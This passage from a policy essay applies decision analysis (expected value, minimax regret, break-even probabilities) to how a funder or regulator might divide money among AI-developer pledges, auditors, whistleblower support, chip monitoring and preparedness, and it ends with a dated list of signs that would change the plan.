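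Maximin has its own weakness here. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of climate economics, describes it as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. In this table, preparedness never has the highest expected value, whatever the probabilities of the scenarios. If results rise in proportion to spending, splitting the money equally between the assigned auditor and the whistleblower office yields 3, 5.5 and 3.5, which is at least as good as preparedness in every scenario.

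The best argument for preparedness is that it would still help in cases the three columns leave out. The columns cover only developers that made promises and that a regulator or funder can reach. If the harm comes from a foreign developer that promised nothing, or from a stolen model, domestic audits and whistleblower offices may achieve almost nothing. They would then be worth about −1, while preparedness would still be worth about 3.

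### When the developer's intentions are misjudged

A decision-maker who mistakes concealment for good faith expects the values in the left-hand column but gets those in the right-hand one. The value of the pledge falls by 9 units, from 6 to −3. The developer-paid auditor loses 7, the assigned auditor loses 2, and preparedness loses nothing. The whistleblower office gains 3 and compute monitoring gains 4, since they are most useful against a developer with something to hide.

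Mistaking a developer that gives way for one that keeps its word is probably a more common error. In that case, the pledge loses 5 and the developer-paid auditor loses 2, but the assigned auditor gains 3. An assigned auditor is therefore a fairly good choice for someone who trusts developers but expects them to give way occasionally.

Too much distrust also lowers the return. A funder who is sure of concealment would choose compute monitoring or a whistleblower office and expect 5 units. If the developer keeps its word, monitoring yields only 1 unit and the office 2, when the pledge would have yielded 6. The shortfall is 5 units for monitoring and 4 for the office. A funder who chose the pledge and met a concealing developer would get −3 units instead of 5, a shortfall of 8.

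This makes misplaced trust look nearly twice as bad as misplaced distrust, but the difference depends on the −3. If a worthless pledge wasted only the money spent on it and left legislators no less willing to fund inspectors, the entry would be −1 and the shortfall would be 6. Anyone who doubts that pledges crowd out stronger measures should therefore regard the two errors as much closer to equally bad.

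### How far the choice depends on the figures

If good faith and concealment are the only possibilities, and c is the chance of concealment, the pledge is worth 6 − 9c and the assigned auditor is worth 4 − 2c. The pledge is therefore better only when c is below 2/7, or about 29%. Two advisers who put the chance of concealment at 5% and 20% would both choose the pledge, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement first.

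Adding the middle scenario makes the pledge much harder to defend. If g is the chance that the developer gives way, the pledge beats the assigned auditor only while

8g + 7c < 2

If the chance of concealment (c) is 5%, the pledge is worth more than the assigned auditor only when the chance that the developer gives way (g) is below about 21%. The 15% used above looks low, because four leading developers have weakened their promises to pause. If the developer has a 50% chance of keeping its word, a 40% chance of giving way and a 10% chance of concealment, the assigned auditor is worth 5 and the pledge 3.1. The whistleblower office is worth more than the assigned auditor only when c is above (2 + g) ÷ 5, which is at least 40%.

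The pledge's lead also depends on the figure of 6, which is generous. If that figure were below about 5.4, the pledge would rank behind both kinds of auditor even at the original 80, 15 and 5%. A funder who expects the money to buy only general promises should use a much lower figure.

Minimax regret depends on the list of options here too. The assigned auditor wins clearly on the full list partly because that list includes an option the funder would never buy. If the funder drops the pledge and the developer-paid auditor because they fail the no-regret test, the best result in the first column falls from 6 to 4. The assigned auditor, compute monitoring and the whistleblower office then tie with a largest regret of 3, and preparedness stays at 4.

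Splitting the money gives steadier results. Giving half to the assigned auditor and half to preparedness yields 3.5, 5 and 2.5, with a largest regret of 2.5 against the full list. The smallest largest regret any split can achieve is 2.4, with 80% for the assigned auditor and 20% for the whistleblower office. The difference of 0.1 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the table, so a funder could choose between these splits for other reasons, such as whether developers beyond the law's reach are a serious concern.

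One person's table is weak support for a large grant. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses a fuller test, deriving candidate climate policies from 100 model structures in the published literature and comparing their largest regrets across a range of possible futures. A funder could do a small version in an afternoon by asking ten people who disagree about AI companies to fill in the table separately. A funding split that keeps regret low in nearly all ten tables would be better than one that does best in the average table.

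### Measures that help or hinder each other

The table treats each measure as if nobody had bought the others. Tips and audits are worth more together. Suppose an audit finds a breach 40% of the time by itself and 90% of the time after a tip, and that employees send a tip in 30% of cases. The combined rate is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

or 55%. Under the deterrence condition for the inspection game, the penalty needed to deter a breach worth $50 million then falls from $125 million to about $91 million.

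Tips add more when the audit is weak. If an unaided audit finds only 10% of breaches, the same tips raise the rate to 34%. But this assumes that the auditor can demand the file the tip mentions, which an auditor with little access can't do. It also assumes that tips are as common for well-hidden breaches as for poorly hidden ones. If employees report only what the auditor would have found anyway, the rate stays at about 40%.

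Evidence from ordinary fraud supports the combination. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* summarises 2,402 cases that members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners investigated. Tips were almost three times as likely as internal audits to uncover a fraud, and 55% of tips came from employees. Median losses were $100,000 at companies with a hotline and $150,000 at those without. Losses were half as large at companies that used surprise audits as at those that didn't. Well-run companies are probably more likely to have hotlines and surprise audits, so these figures may exaggerate their effect.

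Tips can also help a regulator decide where to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) examines why the extra random inspections in Gujarat achieved so little. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose. In simulations, targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

This is a reason not to rely on random inspection alone. A regulator could choose most visits at random and reserve some for following up on tips. An AI regulator has only a handful of companies to watch, so targeting inspections well mostly means knowing which records to examine.

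Compute monitoring covers a different gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a developer declares and looking for what it hasn't declared. Audits work better for the first task and chip records for the second. Suppose half of all serious breaches are secret training runs and half are suppressed test results. Suppose also that audits with tips find 55% of each kind, while chip records expose 60% of the secret runs and none of the suppressed results. Adding chip records to the audits would then raise the overall detection rate from 55% to 68.5%, entirely by exposing more secret runs.

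Baker and colleagues count six largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. These three need relatively little preparation, while the layers that rely on chips or devices attached to them need more research. Interviews are the easiest to add to an audit, but they fail against skilled liars.

Some of these measures can undermine each other. Beri and Baker warn that companies might use a very generous whistleblower programme as a reason to resist voluntary or compulsory audits. They suggest that a slower introduction may work better in some industries. A legislator who needs both should probably start by protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, and secure auditors' access before proposing large rewards. Developer-paid audits could also hinder assigned ones if companies argue that a second auditor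 would only repeat the work.

### What to pay for first

UK Climate Risk's *Technical report (CCRA3-IA)* identifies early priorities for climate adaptation over the next five years: actions with low regret, decisions that could lock in a bad result, and work with a long lead time. By the same rule, an AI safety measure should be funded early if it is easy to reverse, may become impossible later, or is slow to build.

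Technical monitoring takes the longest to build. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips to count their operations would need 18 months to four years of development, then four more years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, they would be in common use between mid-2032 and early 2035. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a training run that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 76 by the earlier date and about five by the later one. The meters would therefore be useful mainly for monitoring the largest models of that time. A funder could pay for the research now, but shouldn't let it delay simpler checks, such as using cloud companies' billing records, which already show which chips a customer uses and for how long.

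Skilled people also take years to train. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists and governments to fund research on, and trials of, the deepest audits, which aren't yet feasible. A whistleblower office needs time to become known and trusted. Beri and Baker note that the American financial programmes started slowly.

Chip records are the clearest example of a measure that may become impossible. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the US export agency's records generally show how many chips companies have shipped over time, not how many are at a site now. An inspector can't tell that a chip is missing without a list of what should be there. Ansari adds that governments can impose rules on chips only while a few companies make nearly all of them, and China is investing heavily to end that concentration.

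Waiting also has a break-even point. Suppose a record of chips costs $2 million a year, so starting it two years later saves $4 million. If there is a 10% chance that a government will then need the record and find it useless because chips went unrecorded during the wait, waiting makes sense only if a working record would be worth less than $40 million. That is small compared with the harm people fear from an uncontrolled frontier model, so the record should probably start early even if it seems unlikely to be used.

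Grants and trials are easier to end than laws or large organisations. A funder who is unsure about assigned auditors can pay for them for a year and then stop, and a regulator can put an end date on a new reporting rule. But nobody can undo a leak of secrets, so compulsory access to a developer's code and detailed chip logs should wait until trials have shown that inspectors can protect them.

A funder with $20 million for the first year might divide it as follows.

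| Use | Amount | What it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | $8 million | Six audits at about $1 million each, back-checks of a fifth of the work, and training for new auditors |
| Whistleblower support | $4 million | Lawyers, independent technical advice, and living costs after a dismissal |
| Compute monitoring | $4 million | A trial record of chips, and research on checking what they do |
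| Preparedness | $4 million | Sixteen engineers, who could check and repair about 800 software flaws |

By the figures in the main table, this division yields 2.8, 5 and 3.4. Its largest regret is 3.2, higher than the best split's 2.4, but it covers four ways things could go wrong. The funder can't force a developer to accept an auditor, but it could offer free audits to companies that agree to random assignment and publication of the result, and move the money elsewhere if they refuse.

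A regulator can start with inexpensive measures that need no new law, such as a contact point staffed at night and guidance on what employees may tell an auditor. A legislator who can pass only one bill should prioritize access, assignment and protection from retaliation. Higher fines can come later, because they deter little until someone is likely to discover a breach.

### Signs that should change the plan

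Whoever adopts such a plan should write down in advance what would change it and who will check whether that has happened. Otherwise each side will read the next event as proof of what it already believed. The 31 December and 31 January deadlines below come from the companies' meeting with the White House task force, which Stan reported. The early January date comes from the congressional calendar. The June date is a suggestion, and the last date depends on Congress passing the Chip Security Act in December.

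| Date | What to look for | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Whether the six companies publish what their auditors may examine and report | If they publish only names, change nothing. If auditors may publish freely, spend less on duplicating their work |
| Early January 2027 | Whether the defence bill includes the Chip Security Act and the whistleblower amendment | If the chip rules pass, move money from checks on exported chips to records of chips in the US. If the whistleblower amendment fails, spend more on legal help |
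| 31 January 2027 | Whether the minimum internal standards are public and precise, and whether the board committees have met | If the standards are secret or vague, spend nothing more on pledges |
| 30 June 2027 | Whether any auditor has published an unwelcome finding, and what the company did next | If none has, treat developer-paid audits as little better than self-reporting |
| December 2027 | Whether the Commerce Department has required location checks on exported chips | If it has not, pay for independent trials of the checks |

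Meeting the December deadline is weak evidence of good faith, since any company can hire an auditor. Holding back a profitable model because an outside auditor objected would be much stronger evidence. Replacing an auditor soon after receiving a critical draft report would be evidence of bad faith.

A sign matters to the plan only if it could move the probabilities past a break-even point. Suppose a funder compares good faith with concealment alone and puts concealment at 20%. An event that is five times as likely with a concealing developer as with an honest one raises that to about 56%. The whistleblower office overtakes the assigned auditor at 40%, so the funder should move money from the auditor to the office. An event only 1.5 times as likely raises the probability to about 27%, still below the 2/7 (about 29%) at which even the pledge falls behind.

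Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, since a change to a model can make a correct finding misleading within days. A funder could apply the same rule to its own plan by reviewing the table whenever a developer releases a much more capable model, changes its safety framework or replaces its auditor.
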